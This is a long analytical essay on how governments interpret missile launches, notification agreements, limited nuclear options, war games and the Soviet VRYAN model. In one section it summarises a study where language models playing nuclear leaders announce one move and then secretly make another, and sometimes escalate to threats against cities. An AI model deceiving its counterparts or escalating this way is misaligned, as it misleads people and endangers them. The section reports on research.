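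By the spring of 2026, warnings of Oreshnik launches were arriving in advance. In May, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that American and European partners had passed on information about preparations for an Oreshnik strike, according to Soha's Vietnamese report *Nga đang chuẩn bị một cuộc tấn công quy mô lớn*. The report also cites an estimate by Ukraine's foreign intelligence service that Russia had three or four of the missiles in service at the end of January. A stock that small limits what can follow a first Oreshnik, at least from the same type of launcher. In June, RFE/RL's *СМИ* (the Russian abbreviation for "the media") relayed reports that Russia had told the United States of a possible Oreshnik launch before 14 June. Such a notice would cover a range of days, as Norway's letter did.

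### China's tests in the Pacific

China normally tests its long-range missiles over its own territory. On 25 September 2024, it fired one from the island of Hainan into the open Pacific, near French Polynesia, for the first time since 1980. Geo News' *China says successfully conducted test missile launch in Pacific Ocean* (2026) reports that analysts thought it was a DF-31, which can carry a thermonuclear warhead, though this one carried a dummy. The Pentagon said it had received some advance notice, which it welcomed, while Japan complained that it had received no notice of a missile launch.

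A test like this looks more like an attack than an ordinary Chinese test does. The missile has intercontinental range, it leaves Chinese airspace, and for part of the boost phase the strip of possible targets includes other countries. Washington knew before launch that this one was a test because of the notice and the warnings to ships and aircraft.

China repeated the exercise on 6 July 2026, this time from a submarine. *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean* (Khaliq and Gokce, 2026) reports that the Chinese navy called it routine annual training aimed at no particular country, and that China had told Australia, New Zealand and Japan beforehand. A maritime intelligence company had also published images of two Chinese tracking ships in the Pacific, which was evidence that did not depend on China's word. A navy needs ships near the path to measure a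 missile's performance, but they are of little use in an attack. China could have sent the ships as a disguise, but that is more expensive than sending a false notice.

Nobody seriously doubted that this was a test, but governments disagreed about its purpose. Taiwan's government called it an attempt to intimidate, and Australia's foreign minister called it destabilising. Robert Underwood, a Pacific security analyst quoted in Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests*, objected that the missile had flown over island states, unlike American tests from California to the Marshall Islands. Even if software had correctly identified the vehicle, payload and splash point, that would not have helped resolve the disagreement.

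### What states have agreed to tell each other

The United States objected more to China's notice of its submarine missile launch than to the launch itself. *US says China gave only hours' warning before Pacific submarine missile launch* (Frontado, 2026) quotes the State Department's complaint that the notice came only hours ahead and lacked key details. At the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in August, the American representative said China had given at most two hours' notice, according to China Military's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026). China's ambassador replied that the notice had been a gesture of goodwill.

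No rule required China to send a launch notification. These notices usually tell other states roughly when a rocket will fly, from where, and where it will come down. States exchange them under several arrangements with very different coverage.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Launches covered | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 agreement | United States and Russia | Intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 24 hours |
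| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | 145 states | Ballistic missiles and space launchers, loosely defined | None fixed |
| India–Pakistan agreement, 2005 | India and Pakistan | Flight tests of ballistic missiles | Three days |
| Proposal of August 2026 | 41 governments, addressed to all | Intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, space launchers | 24 hours |

Gaps in the notification agreements matter for the cases above. The 1988 agreement covers only missiles that have a range above 5,500 kilometres or are launched from submarines, so it did not oblige Russia to announce the Oreshnik launch. The Indian and Pakistani agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and no agreement could provide advance notice of an accidental launch. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined the voluntary Hague Code. China has a separate notification agreement with Russia but none with the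 United States.

The oldest of these arrangements, the 1988 agreement on launch notifications, has continued beyond the treaty that relied on it. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. On the day it expired, TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* reported a Russian military analyst's appeal to continue the notifications. The 1988 agreement gave them a separate legal basis, and both countries were still honouring it in August, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026).

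The 41 governments wanted each notice to give the missile's general class, the time window, the launch area and the planned direction. Their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2026) argues that this would reduce the risk of miscalculation without limiting anyone's weapons. China rejected it, and its ambassador complained that others were using China's goodwill for "geopolitical calculations" (quoted in Gokce, *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*, 2026).

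Little had changed by December 2026. American and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in early November, and their governments had promised to finish a memorandum on it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Later that month Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

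### How much a notice is worth

A notice is a statement by the launching state, so its value depends on how often that state would lie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country announces 99 of every 100 tests and would send a false test notice before one in 100 attacks. A notice would then be 99 times as likely before a test as before an attack. If the country would lie before half of its attacks, a notice would be only about twice as likely before a test. Nobody can measure how often attackers would lie, for the same reason that nobody can measure how opening attacks begin.

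A missing launch notice is also evidence of an attack, and it is stronger evidence when the country usually announces its tests. If a country announces 99 tests in 100 and would attack without any notice, silence is 100 times as likely before an attack as before a test. If it announces only half its tests, silence is only twice as likely. Other countries therefore have a practical reason to want regular notices from China, because they would make an unannounced launch stronger evidence of an attack and reduce the number of harmless launches that come as a surprise.

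Notices can also get lost within the government that receives them. If one notice in 20 never reaches the crew on duty, about 6% of tests will seem unannounced to that crew, and a missing notice will favor an attack over a test by only about 17 to 1, down from 100 to 1. A program could help at little risk by keeping every notice in one place and checking each new launch against the announced site, time window and direction, which requires no judgment about intentions. The Russian radar crews had no such system in 1995.

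The same program could test part of the statement. If a notice names an impact area in the ocean, the program can check it against the launch data soon after burnout. A false notice would therefore give an attacker only a few minutes of cover for a missile aimed at a city. The check is much weaker against a missile meant to blind radars, because it could follow the announced path until its warhead exploded. The check also can't show why a missile was launched. Russia's warning before the Dnipro strike was accurate as far as anybody knows, but a government that trusted it completely would still have had to ask what Russia meant by the strike.

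A state may also give notice of an attack that it wants the other side to survive. On 23 June 2025, Iran fired conventional missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, in response to the American bombing of its nuclear sites. Trump thanked Iran for the early notice, which had let people get out of the way. Iran's security council said that it had fired as many missiles as the United States had dropped bombs. A radar could count the missiles, but recognizing the number as a message about proportion required that statement and knowledge of the earlier raid.

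Governments sometimes avoid misinterpretation by not launching. In March 2022, a few days after Russia invaded Ukraine and raised the readiness of its nuclear forces, the United States postponed a routine Minuteman III test, and later cancelled it, so that Russia would not misread it. If states hold back tests during crises, a larger share of the missiles launched then will be attacks, so the prior probability that an unexplained launch is an attack should rise.

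### Eight launches and no attack

The eight launches are the two Norwegian rockets, the North Korean launch, the BrahMos accident, the two Oreshnik strikes and the two Chinese tests. None was a nuclear attack, and no government responded to any of them as one. Even if the launches had been independent and equally difficult to interpret, eight correct judgments out of eight would be consistent with a true error rate as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level. They were neither independent nor equally difficult. In three cases the receiving government had read a notice of the launch, which left little to interpret.

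The most serious error would be failing to recognise a real attack, but the record contains no real attacks, so it can't show how often that would happen. Estimating how often a harmless launch is mistaken for an attack would require a count of all harmless launches. Crews deal with thousands of these a year, and outsiders hear only about the few that cause trouble, so the famous cases are weak evidence of how often the ordinary procedure goes wrong.

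Podvig's point that Russia would not launch in response to a single missile is reassuring when that missile is a research rocket. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty during the Soviet false alarm of 1983, reasoned similarly. According to Chatham House, he thought a real first strike would involve more than five missiles and come from more than one base. The inference that a launch is too small to be an attack has been right every time so far, but it has never been tested against an opponent who planned around it. An attacker who wanted to blind radars or kill the leadership first would rely on the defender to make that inference.

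Some launches are also hard to label even in hindsight. Training a program on the Dnipro launch would require a single label for its purpose, but "test", "reprisal" and "threat" are all reasonable. The label for the North Korean launch of 1998 would depend on whether an American or a Japanese analyst chose it.

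## Demonstration shots and limited strikes

No state has fired a nuclear missile as a warning or launched a small nuclear strike at another nuclear power, so nobody has had to recognise either. But governments have planned for both since the early Cold War, and officials have rehearsed them in exercises and war games. Every plan includes a guess about how the adversary will interpret a few missiles, and the games roughly test those guesses.

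### Nuclear use as a message

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, set out the best-known version of the idea during the Berlin crisis of 1961, when Western forces would probably have lost a conventional battle for the city. In a paper for the Kennedy administration, he argued that if the West used nuclear weapons over Berlin, it should use a few of them to show the Soviet leaders how close general war had come, and that what the explosions destroyed would hardly matter. He argued more generally in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the threat of further damage can make an enemy give way, but damage already done cannot, because giving way will not undo it.

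A demonstration shot therefore works only if the victim notices what the attacker held back. The Soviet leaders would have had to conclude that the West could have sent more missiles, that it would send them if the fighting went on, and that it would not if the Soviets stopped. Launch data are weak evidence for any of these conclusions. In the worked example of a lone missile, the sensor reading only doubled the odds that the launch was a demonstration shot rather than an opening attack. The attacker would have to send the rest of the message another way, such as over a hotline between the capitals, and the victim would have to believe it.

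### The American limited options

A week after taking office in January 1969, Richard Nixon went to the Pentagon for a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war. In *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, Burr (2005) uses declassified records to reconstruct what followed. The plan offered five kinds of attack, all enormous. By 1973 the smallest still used 2,500 warheads, according to the State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, a multi-agency study for the White House.

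Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, thought that nobody would believe a threat to carry out such an attack, and spent five years pressing for smaller ones. In January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242). It ordered "limited nuclear employment options" that would show an enemy both the seriousness of the situation and a "desire to exercise restraint". The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told Congress that the country needed options "other than suicide or surrender", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger’s Limited Nuclear Options* (2006).

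The planners knew that the enemy would have to notice the restraint. In *Nuclear Policy*, a memorandum sent to Nixon with the draft order, Kissinger wrote that the options must set "clear boundaries on the scale of the attack". The working group proposed three ways to do this. American forces would strike only within a defined area. They would leave the targets enemy leaders valued most unharmed, as hostages. They would also spare the enemy's command, communications and surveillance systems, so that its leaders could "discern the nature of US attacks", hold back their own forces and negotiate.

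A victim is more likely to recognize a limited strike if the attacker spares its surveillance systems, because a minute without further detected launches is evidence against a larger attack only if the victim's radars still work. The choice of targets is also evidence, since an attacker planning a large strike has a strong reason to hit the leadership and the radars early. A missile heading for a remote airfield is therefore less likely to be the start of a large strike than one heading for the capital, though it could still be.

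The working group acknowledged that the idea assumed both sides had limits on the losses they would accept, and that it might fail if the enemy "lacks the means to pause and reconsider". The Americans could not be sure they had those means either. Burr quotes a history of an earlier Pentagon study, which found that the main American command centres were not capable and survivable enough to run a limited nuclear war.

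Several officials doubted that the Soviets would recognise a limited strike as limited. In April 1973 General John Meyer, who headed Strategic Air Command, the force of bombers and land-based missiles, was sceptical that they would regard any attack "exceeding a few missiles" as limited, particularly in a crisis. That summer Kissinger said the Soviets "will be looking for excuses not to escalate". William Colby, the head of the CIA, answered that they could escalate through misunderstanding or "a misguessing of indications". In August 1974 a CIA study judged that the Soviets might adopt limited nuclear operations in Europe or against China, but were less likely to do so between continents. If so, Soviet officers interpreting a small American strike would have had no equivalent in their own war plans.

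At a meeting in May 1969, Kissinger suggested that the Soviets might choose a small attack because killing 180 million people was not rational. R. Jack Smith, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, called this the "least likely contingency" and said that one could not believe the Soviets would launch a few missiles at the United States. Anyone who holds that belief will tend to interpret a real limited strike as a sensor fault or the start of a larger attack.

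The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American research group, argues that every later administration accepted the direction set in 1974. Limited options are therefore a lasting part of American planning, and any estimate of the prior for a US launch should give them some weight.

### NATO's warning shot

The strategy NATO adopted in 1967 had three stages: direct defence, deliberate escalation and a general nuclear response. A demonstration shot would have been part of deliberate escalation. In November 1981 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, told a Senate committee that NATO had contingency plans to fire a nuclear weapon as a demonstration. The next day Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, disputed that such plans existed. A Soviet analyst trying to judge how likely a demonstration shot was could not have learned much from these conflicting statements.

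France has been clearer. In 2020 President Emmanuel Macron said that France might give an aggressor a single nuclear warning, which it would not repeat, to restore deterrence. Because adversaries know about this option, they can more easily interpret a lone French missile. The announcement also commits France to one shot, so a second missile would suggest that the warning stage was over.

The National Security Archive has published the scenario of Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in which staff practised releasing nuclear weapons under wartime conditions. In the scenario, the side representing NATO made a limited nuclear attack that failed to stop the enemy, so its commanders proposed "follow on use" and carried it out on the morning of 11 November 1983. This is weak evidence of how a real enemy would react. A failed first attack gave the staff more to practise, so the planners had a reason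 to include one whatever they expected of the Soviets. The scenario does show that NATO's planners had prepared for an enemy who ignored the message of a limited attack.

### The discrimination problem

In 2018 the Trump administration proposed putting a low-yield nuclear warhead on some American submarine-launched Trident missiles. Its defenders argued that Russia might use a small nuclear weapon on the battlefield, expecting the United States to do nothing rather than respond with a huge one. One of them argued in War on the Rocks that the Russian military had prepared and exercised such attacks despite the existing American arsenal, so it must believe Washington lacked a credible response. The warhead, the W76-2, was in service by February 2020, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Strengthening Deterrence and Reducing Nuclear Risks*.

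Narang (2018), in *The Discrimination Problem*, objected that the receiver would not know which warhead was coming. A Trident can carry up to eight warheads of about 100 or 455 kilotons each, for a total of as much as 3.6 megatons. The new version would carry a single warhead, which Narang put at about 20 kilotons. Warning systems can detect the launch point and perhaps the type of missile, but no sensor can measure a warhead's yield before it explodes. Even if radar showed only one warhead, the receiver might not trust the reading. Narang concluded that a state seeing one Trident "has no choice but to react" as if the Americans had begun a full-scale nuclear war. He wanted submarine missiles to carry only large warheads, so that the receiver could interpret a launch in only one way. He thought a low-yield cruise missile would be less dangerous because it flies differently and carries one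 warhead.

Long (2018), in *Discrimination Details Matter*, accepted that sensors cannot measure yield but thought the new warhead would change very little. British submarines carry missiles from the same pool as the American ones, and some have carried a low-yield warhead for decades. A Trident launched from the Atlantic could therefore already have been a small strike or a large one. Long also thought Narang had overstated the number of warheads on each missile. The New START treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, and the United States counted 240 deployed Tridents. Eight warheads on each would make 1,920, without any land-based missiles or bombers, so the usual load was probably five or fewer. Russian inspectors could check the number of warheads on selected missiles, and radar could count them once they separated.

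Long also argued that context would help Russia interpret a single Trident launch. The United States planned to use the low-yield warhead mainly in response to a limited Russian nuclear attack. After such an attack, Russian officers would expect a limited reply, and a single Trident would look like one. A lone Trident in peacetime would be much harder to interpret, but Long said neither Washington nor London would ever consider firing one.

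The treaty argument is much weaker than it was in 2018, because inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and New START expired in February 2026. Long had said that supporters of the warhead should want to keep the treaty's inspections. The radar argument still holds, but it depends on detecting the missile in time. In Blair's timeline of an intercontinental attack, radars detect a missile 10 to 15 minutes after launch, and a Trident fired from nearby waters could land soon after that.

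Narang and Long agree about what the sensors can measure but disagree about what a frightened government would do with the data. The government's choice depends on how much it would lose by waiting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaders assign 100 points of harm to answering a limited strike with everything they have, which would bring on general war. If their country has missile submarines hidden at sea, waiting for the impact during an opening attack might add only 10 points of harm, because they could still retaliate. They do better to wait unless the probability of an opening attack exceeds 100 in 110, or 91%. If one attack could destroy their whole arsenal, waiting might add 100 points, and the threshold falls to 50%. The fearful adviser from the earlier example, who put the chance of an opening attack at 81% after seeing one missile, would wait in the first country and fire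 in the second. The hopeful adviser, who put it at 38%, would wait in both.

Narang acknowledges that his conclusion fits a small arsenal best, calling the danger certain for North Korea, possible for China and plausible for Russia. "No choice" is too strong for a country with Russia's forces. To justify launching everything at a 5% probability of an opening attack, its leaders would have to think that waiting during a real attack was at least 19 times as bad as starting a general war by mistake.

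### Russia's rule for incoming missiles

In August 2020, Major General Andrei Sterlin and Colonel Alexander Khryapin of the Russian General Staff wrote in the armed forces' newspaper that warning crews cannot tell whether a ballistic missile is nuclear or conventional. Russia would therefore treat any ballistic missile fired at its territory as nuclear, according to Air Force Times' *Russia warns it will see any incoming missile as nuclear* (2020). The officers directed the warning at the United States, which was developing long-range conventional weapons.

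Russia's official nuclear policy, in both the June 2020 version and the one President Vladimir Putin signed in November 2024, lists reliable information about a launch of ballistic missiles attacking Russia or its allies among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use. The missiles do not have to be nuclear. The 2024 version added a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border.

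A program could easily apply the officers' rule, which is based only on the type of vehicle and its destination. Because the rule does not depend on payload or purpose, it is a policy about how to respond rather than an inference about the attacker. It is useful to Russia as a deterrent, since an American president who believed it would see no advantage in keeping a strike small.

Russia does not seem to follow the rule literally. The 2020 article left the scale of any response to the country's leaders, depending on the situation. According to Podvig, Russia's standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on its own soil. The best evidence comes from 19 November 2024, the day Putin signed the new policy, when Ukraine fired American-made ATACMS ballistic missiles at an arsenal in Russia's Bryansk region. Russia did not treat them as nuclear because its officers knew that ATACMS has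 no nuclear warhead and that Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, facts that the rule leaves out. Two days later Russia fired the Oreshnik at Dnipro, trusting that nobody would apply the same rule to a missile that can carry a nuclear warhead.

A program that applied the published rule would have raised a nuclear alarm over the missiles fired at Bryansk. Those were short-range missiles from a non-nuclear state, though, and Russia might be much more worried about a lone Trident.

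### What the war games found

The most ambitious American test of limited nuclear use was a secret 1983 war game called Proud Prophet. In 2026 Frank Jones, a fellow at the US Army War College, described it in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, using a heavily redacted official report and participants' recollections. Schelling had proposed the game and directed the umpires. Several hundred people played in real time, day and night, for 12 days. The team playing the Soviet Union worked from Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Weinberger and General John Vessey, the country's most senior officer, secretly made the American decisions through stand-ins.

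The war began with a biological attack on Bonn, and the NATO side took four days to work out who was responsible. After a Soviet invasion and chemical attacks on air bases, Weinberger ordered a limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team replied in kind and the front stabilised, but both sides then used larger weapons against ports, bridges and other targets across Europe. They explained their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Later strikes on Soviet military bases also damaged cities. Weinberger finally ordered a general nuclear attack, and half a billion people died in the game.

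The Soviet players appear to have recognised a small strike as small. They answered nuclear artillery with weapons of a similar size, as players would if they had understood the limit but rejected the invitation to stop. Misreading seems to have mattered more later. The official report concluded that signals which one side thought "simple and clear" were "hard for the other side to understand". Phillip Karber, who ran the game and stood in for Weinberger, instead remembers the Soviets answering limited strikes with massive retaliation. His account is hard to reconcile with a sequence in which they first replied in kind and Weinberger took the final step, and the unredacted parts of the report do not resolve the conflict.

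Proud Prophet was also a single game. Americans played the Soviet side, so the finding that the Soviets would not accept a ceasefire partly reflects what American experts had assumed about Soviet plans. Artillery fire on a battlefield is a poor comparison for a missile crossing an ocean that a president has minutes to identify.

Jones writes that games in 2004 and 2018 had similar outcomes. In a 2022 game about a war over Taiwan, run by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, the Chinese side set off a nuclear weapon near Hawaii as a demonstration. This came late in the game, so there was little chance to see how the American side would interpret it.

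*The Bomb* (2020), by the journalist Fred Kaplan, describes a war game from the Obama years that is more informative because two groups faced the same strike. In the scenario, Russia invaded a Baltic state and then fired one low-yield nuclear weapon at NATO forces. The deputy heads of the national security agencies chose to respond with conventional forces and diplomatic pressure. About a month later, their superiors played the same scenario and chose a small nuclear strike on Belarus, which had taken no part in the war. Both groups seem to have understood that the Russian attack was limited, but they disagreed about how to respond.

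But neither group had to interpret a launch while the missile was still in the air, because the scenario told them what had exploded and where. These games are therefore better evidence about what officials do once they know that a strike was small than about whether they could recognise a small strike from launch data.

### Language models forecasting a rival

Telling a limited strike from an opening attack depends on forecasting whether more missiles will follow. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested a related skill in language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides forecast the rival's next move, announced their own and then secretly made a move that could differ from the announcement.

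The models chose from 30 options described in words, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. For the analysis, Payne scored each option on a numerical scale: 0 for doing nothing hostile, 80 for major conventional operations, 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for a limited use of nuclear weapons, 850 for a threat to destroy cities and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The table shows how far the forecasts were from what the rival then did.

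| Model | Within 50 points | Average error | Rival went at least 200 points higher than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 85 points | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 97 points | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 149 points | 8% |

These figures slightly overstate the models' accuracy. Major conventional operations and nuclear signalling are only 45 points apart, so a model that predicted a conventional attack still counts as accurate if the rival issued a nuclear alert. Many moves were also at the low end of the ladder, where the options are close together. A fair benchmark would be a program that always predicts that the rival will repeat its last move, which might do well in a game where players often do so.

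Severe underestimates matter most for a warning system, and some of the worst came near deadlines. GPT-5.2 had usually held back in games with no deadline, and its rivals learned to expect that, but it escalated sharply when a deadline meant certain defeat. Claude, close to victory on turn 11 of 12, read GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve and forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to attack cities. In another game, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive just before GPT-5.2 chose a large campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. The simulator, which Payne had programmed to make some moves more violent by accident, then raised that move to strategic nuclear war. The same thing happened in a game where Gemini had forecast only a nuclear threat. Both forecasts would have missed by hundreds of points even without the accidents.

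Gemini had noticed in one of these games that GPT-5.2 might be using empty threats to hide a real strike, but it still forecast something milder. The record of earlier moves was accurate, but it came from turns when the rival had less to lose. A warning centre that relies on a long record of harmless launches faces the same problem when a crisis changes what the other government stands to lose.

The accidents also tested whether the receiver considers that nobody ordered a move, which matters for a limited strike. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, and its rivals treated these moves as deliberate and blamed the other leader's character. Accidents were 46 of about 650 moves, or 7%. But only about 106 moves went well beyond what the side making them had announced, and those would worry a rival most. If all the accidents were among them, they made up 43% of the alarming moves.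 The models should have given serious weight to the possibility of an accident in those cases.

Payne tested how well language models forecast the behavior of other language models. None of the models saw a track or a heat signature, the leaders and their histories were invented, and companies have since released much stronger models. Payne notes that the models in an earlier comparison with human experts, by Lamparth and colleagues in 2024, could not reproduce meaningful differences between opponents. Payne's models did describe their rivals differently, and often aptly, but they made their worst forecasting errors even when their descriptions were apt.

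### Nobody starts a war with five missiles

Stanislav Petrov correctly doubted the 1983 report of five American missiles, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. He had other reasons too, including the lack of confirmation from ground radars. But his assumption about the size of an attack no longer matched American plans, because NSDM-242 had ordered options for small strikes more than nine years earlier.

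Petrov was judging whether the missiles existed. If five missiles really are in flight, their small number is no longer a reason to suspect the satellites, and the launch is a test, an accident or some kind of attack. A program that applied his rule to real launches would dismiss any small group of missiles from a single base, including a demonstration shot, a limited strike and the first missiles of an opening attack aimed at the leadership.

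Designers could make the same mistake less visibly by leaving "limited strike" off the list of possible explanations because there are no examples to train on. This is equivalent to giving it a prior of zero, which no amount of data could raise. A safer program would keep a limited strike on its list and report the number of missiles and where they were heading.

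## Adding intelligence to launch data: the Soviet VRYAN model and current projects

Launch data cover only the missiles already in flight, but a government planning to fire more may also move warheads out of storage, send submarines to sea, change how its commanders communicate, and move its leaders to bunkers. Supporters of more ambitious warning software want it to combine these signs with satellite and radar tracks, so that officials who see two missiles have some evidence about whether two hundred more are coming.

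### What a quiet week shows

The idea is sound for a very large attack, which is hard to prepare in secret. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed intelligence work for the White House, gives the example of Soviet forces in about 1980. The Soviets kept no bombers ready for immediate take-off, and preparing a large number of them would have taken hours or perhaps days. Only 15 to 18% of their missile submarines were on patrol or on the way there. To use these forces, or to save them from the American reply, the Soviets had to start work well beforehand, so a week with no sign of preparation was evidence against a full-scale attack.

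American intelligence estimated that 95% of the Soviet missiles in silos, a force with about 4,500 warheads, could launch within minutes. If American satellites had detected two Soviet missiles after a quiet week, the lack of preparations would have made it less likely that the bombers and the submarines in port were about to join in, but it would have been almost no evidence about the missiles in silos.

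The absence of nuclear preparations before the 2024 Oreshnik strike was informative for a similar reason. As far as outsiders know, Russia stores the nuclear warheads for such missiles away from the launchers, so a nuclear strike would have required moving them, which somebody might have seen.

### A score for Soviet strength

The Soviet Union tried a far more ambitious use of wider data. In the mid-1970s the KGB, its main intelligence and security service, developed a computer model called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the small group that ran the country, that it could no longer assess the balance of power with the United States without such a model.

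According to the Board, VRYAN held about 40,000 weighted elements, which reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. State planners supplied secret figures on the budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

The program reduced all this to one number, which measured Soviet power on a scale where American power was fixed at 100. The KGB's experts considered the country safe from an American first strike at 60, with a comfortable margin at 70. By 1984 the score was 45. Below the critical threshold of 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. Reports went to the Politburo once a month.

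The score could fall without any hostile act. If it stood at 50 and American power grew by 10% while Soviet power stayed the same, it would drop to 50 divided by 1.1, or about 45. A decade of strong growth in the American computer industry or a run of bad Soviet harvests would have moved the score towards the danger line.

KGB analysts linked the score to an attack through their premise that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The Board did not have the list of the model's elements, some of which were political, but the output measured relative strength. A score of 45 would have been about as likely whether or not the American president was planning a war. Its likelihood ratio was therefore close to one, and it was a warning only to someone who already accepted the KGB's premise.

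The early Cold War was a rough test of that premise. The United States had the only nuclear weapons in the world until 1949 and a huge lead through the 1950s, when the Soviet score would probably have been lower than in 1984, yet it did not attack. American leaders of the 1980s may have been different, but more economic data would not have tested that.

The 40,000 weights had a similar problem. Specialists derived them from one war, which began without nuclear weapons, and there had never been a surprise nuclear attack to check them against. A model with that many weights can look thorough while depending almost entirely on its designers' opinions.

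VRYAN may nevertheless have forecast Soviet decline fairly well, although the KGB read the result as a forecast of attack. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study for the CIA's history centre, describes an estimate that the KGB prepared in early 1981 with a computer program developed several years earlier, probably VRYAN. The estimate concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

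The Board relayed a claim, from a source whose identity is redacted, that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. Soviet military writings held that the side that launched its missiles first had an overwhelming advantage. If the claim was true, a slow economic trend could have started a war that neither government wanted.

### Doubts about the model and the war scare

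The Board found that the score's influence on the Politburo was unclear. The model was apparently not tied to Soviet war plans, and there was no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans around it. The Board suspected that a number appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. That is plausible, but it is a guess about their psychology.

The model may also have been less impressive than it sounds. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, is a collection of East German intelligence files with commentaries. In it, Jones calls the Soviet computer system primitive. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, wrote that Soviet experience showed a danger of "computer application concepts not getting implemented". Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for the British, described a large model for calculating the balance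 of forces, but he placed it in the defence ministry.

The best evidence that the model influenced Soviet leaders is timing. In May 1981, a few months after the gloomy estimate, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and the KGB's chief, Yuri Andropov, addressed a closed meeting of KGB officers. Andropov told them that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, and ordered a worldwide effort to detect it. But Fischer regards the origins of that order as unclear. American ships and aircraft had begun probing close to Soviet borders, and Soviet leaders remembered the German surprise attack of 1941, either of which could have caused the alarm without the model.

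Experts have also disagreed about whether the Soviet fear was real. In 1984 American intelligence agencies twice judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, and that their talk of war was mostly propaganda. In 1990 the Board reviewed hundreds of documents, held more than 75 interviews and concluded that the fear was probably real. Fischer agreed in 1997, but noted that the Kremlin also exploited the fear at home. Historians still argue about how close the world came to war in the autumn of 1983.

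The East German files support both sides to some extent. They confirm that the KGB spent years and hundreds of staff on the search, which would be a lot of effort if it were only for show. Yet the Stasi, East Germany's security service, began systematic collection only in February 1985, more than a year after the supposed peak of danger. Some of the Soviet leaders' fear was probably genuine, but the claim that VRYAN caused it is much weaker.

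### A catalogue of 292 signs

The worldwide search is usually called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". VRYAN adds a letter for "surprise", and the Board used that name for both the model and the search. The model compared the strength of two countries, while officers working on RYaN looked for signs that Western governments were preparing to attack. RYaN was the better idea, because a country about to start a nuclear war is more likely than others to evacuate its leaders.

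KGB stations abroad received their first instructions in November 1981. A longer order went to London in February 1983, with seven immediate tasks and 13 for later. Officers were to watch the places where NATO governments made nuclear decisions, find shelters, estimate blood bank stocks and observe the heads of churches and banks. Moscow believed that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself, so officers who detected the decision might give a week's warning.

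By the mid-1980s the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators under five headings: political, military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. The Stasi thought 226 of them could be covered, at least in part. Jones finds the full catalogue more rational than RYaN's reputation suggests. For instance, its compilers had identified two aircraft from which an American president could command a nuclear war.

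Some indicators on a long list will appear by chance. If each of the 226 did so in one fortnight out of 20, about 11 would appear in an ordinary fortnight. Anyone who did not know this was the usual number would be alarmed to see so many signs of war.

From February 1983 the KGB required reports every two weeks, whether or not there was anything new, which could have shown what normal activity looked like. But the London station often failed to send them, and Moscow praised the alarming ones. It singled out a report about a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting.

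Gordievsky said that officers had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. In March 1984 the London station learned from a British newspaper about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an American base in England. It sent the news to Moscow as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for over three years. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. KGB reports from abroad usually did not name their specific sources, so readers in Moscow could not easily tell when a secret cable only repeated public news.

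Pressure of this kind makes a report almost worthless as evidence. Suppose an honest officer would send an alarming report in 60% of the fortnights before an attack and in 3% of ordinary ones. Each report then multiplies the odds of an attack by 20. If pressure from headquarters raises the figures to 96% and 80%, each report multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Three reports in a row should then multiply the odds by about 1.7, but an analyst who still believed the officers were honest would multiply them by 8,000. A computer would make the same mistake more quickly unless its programmers accounted for the pressure.

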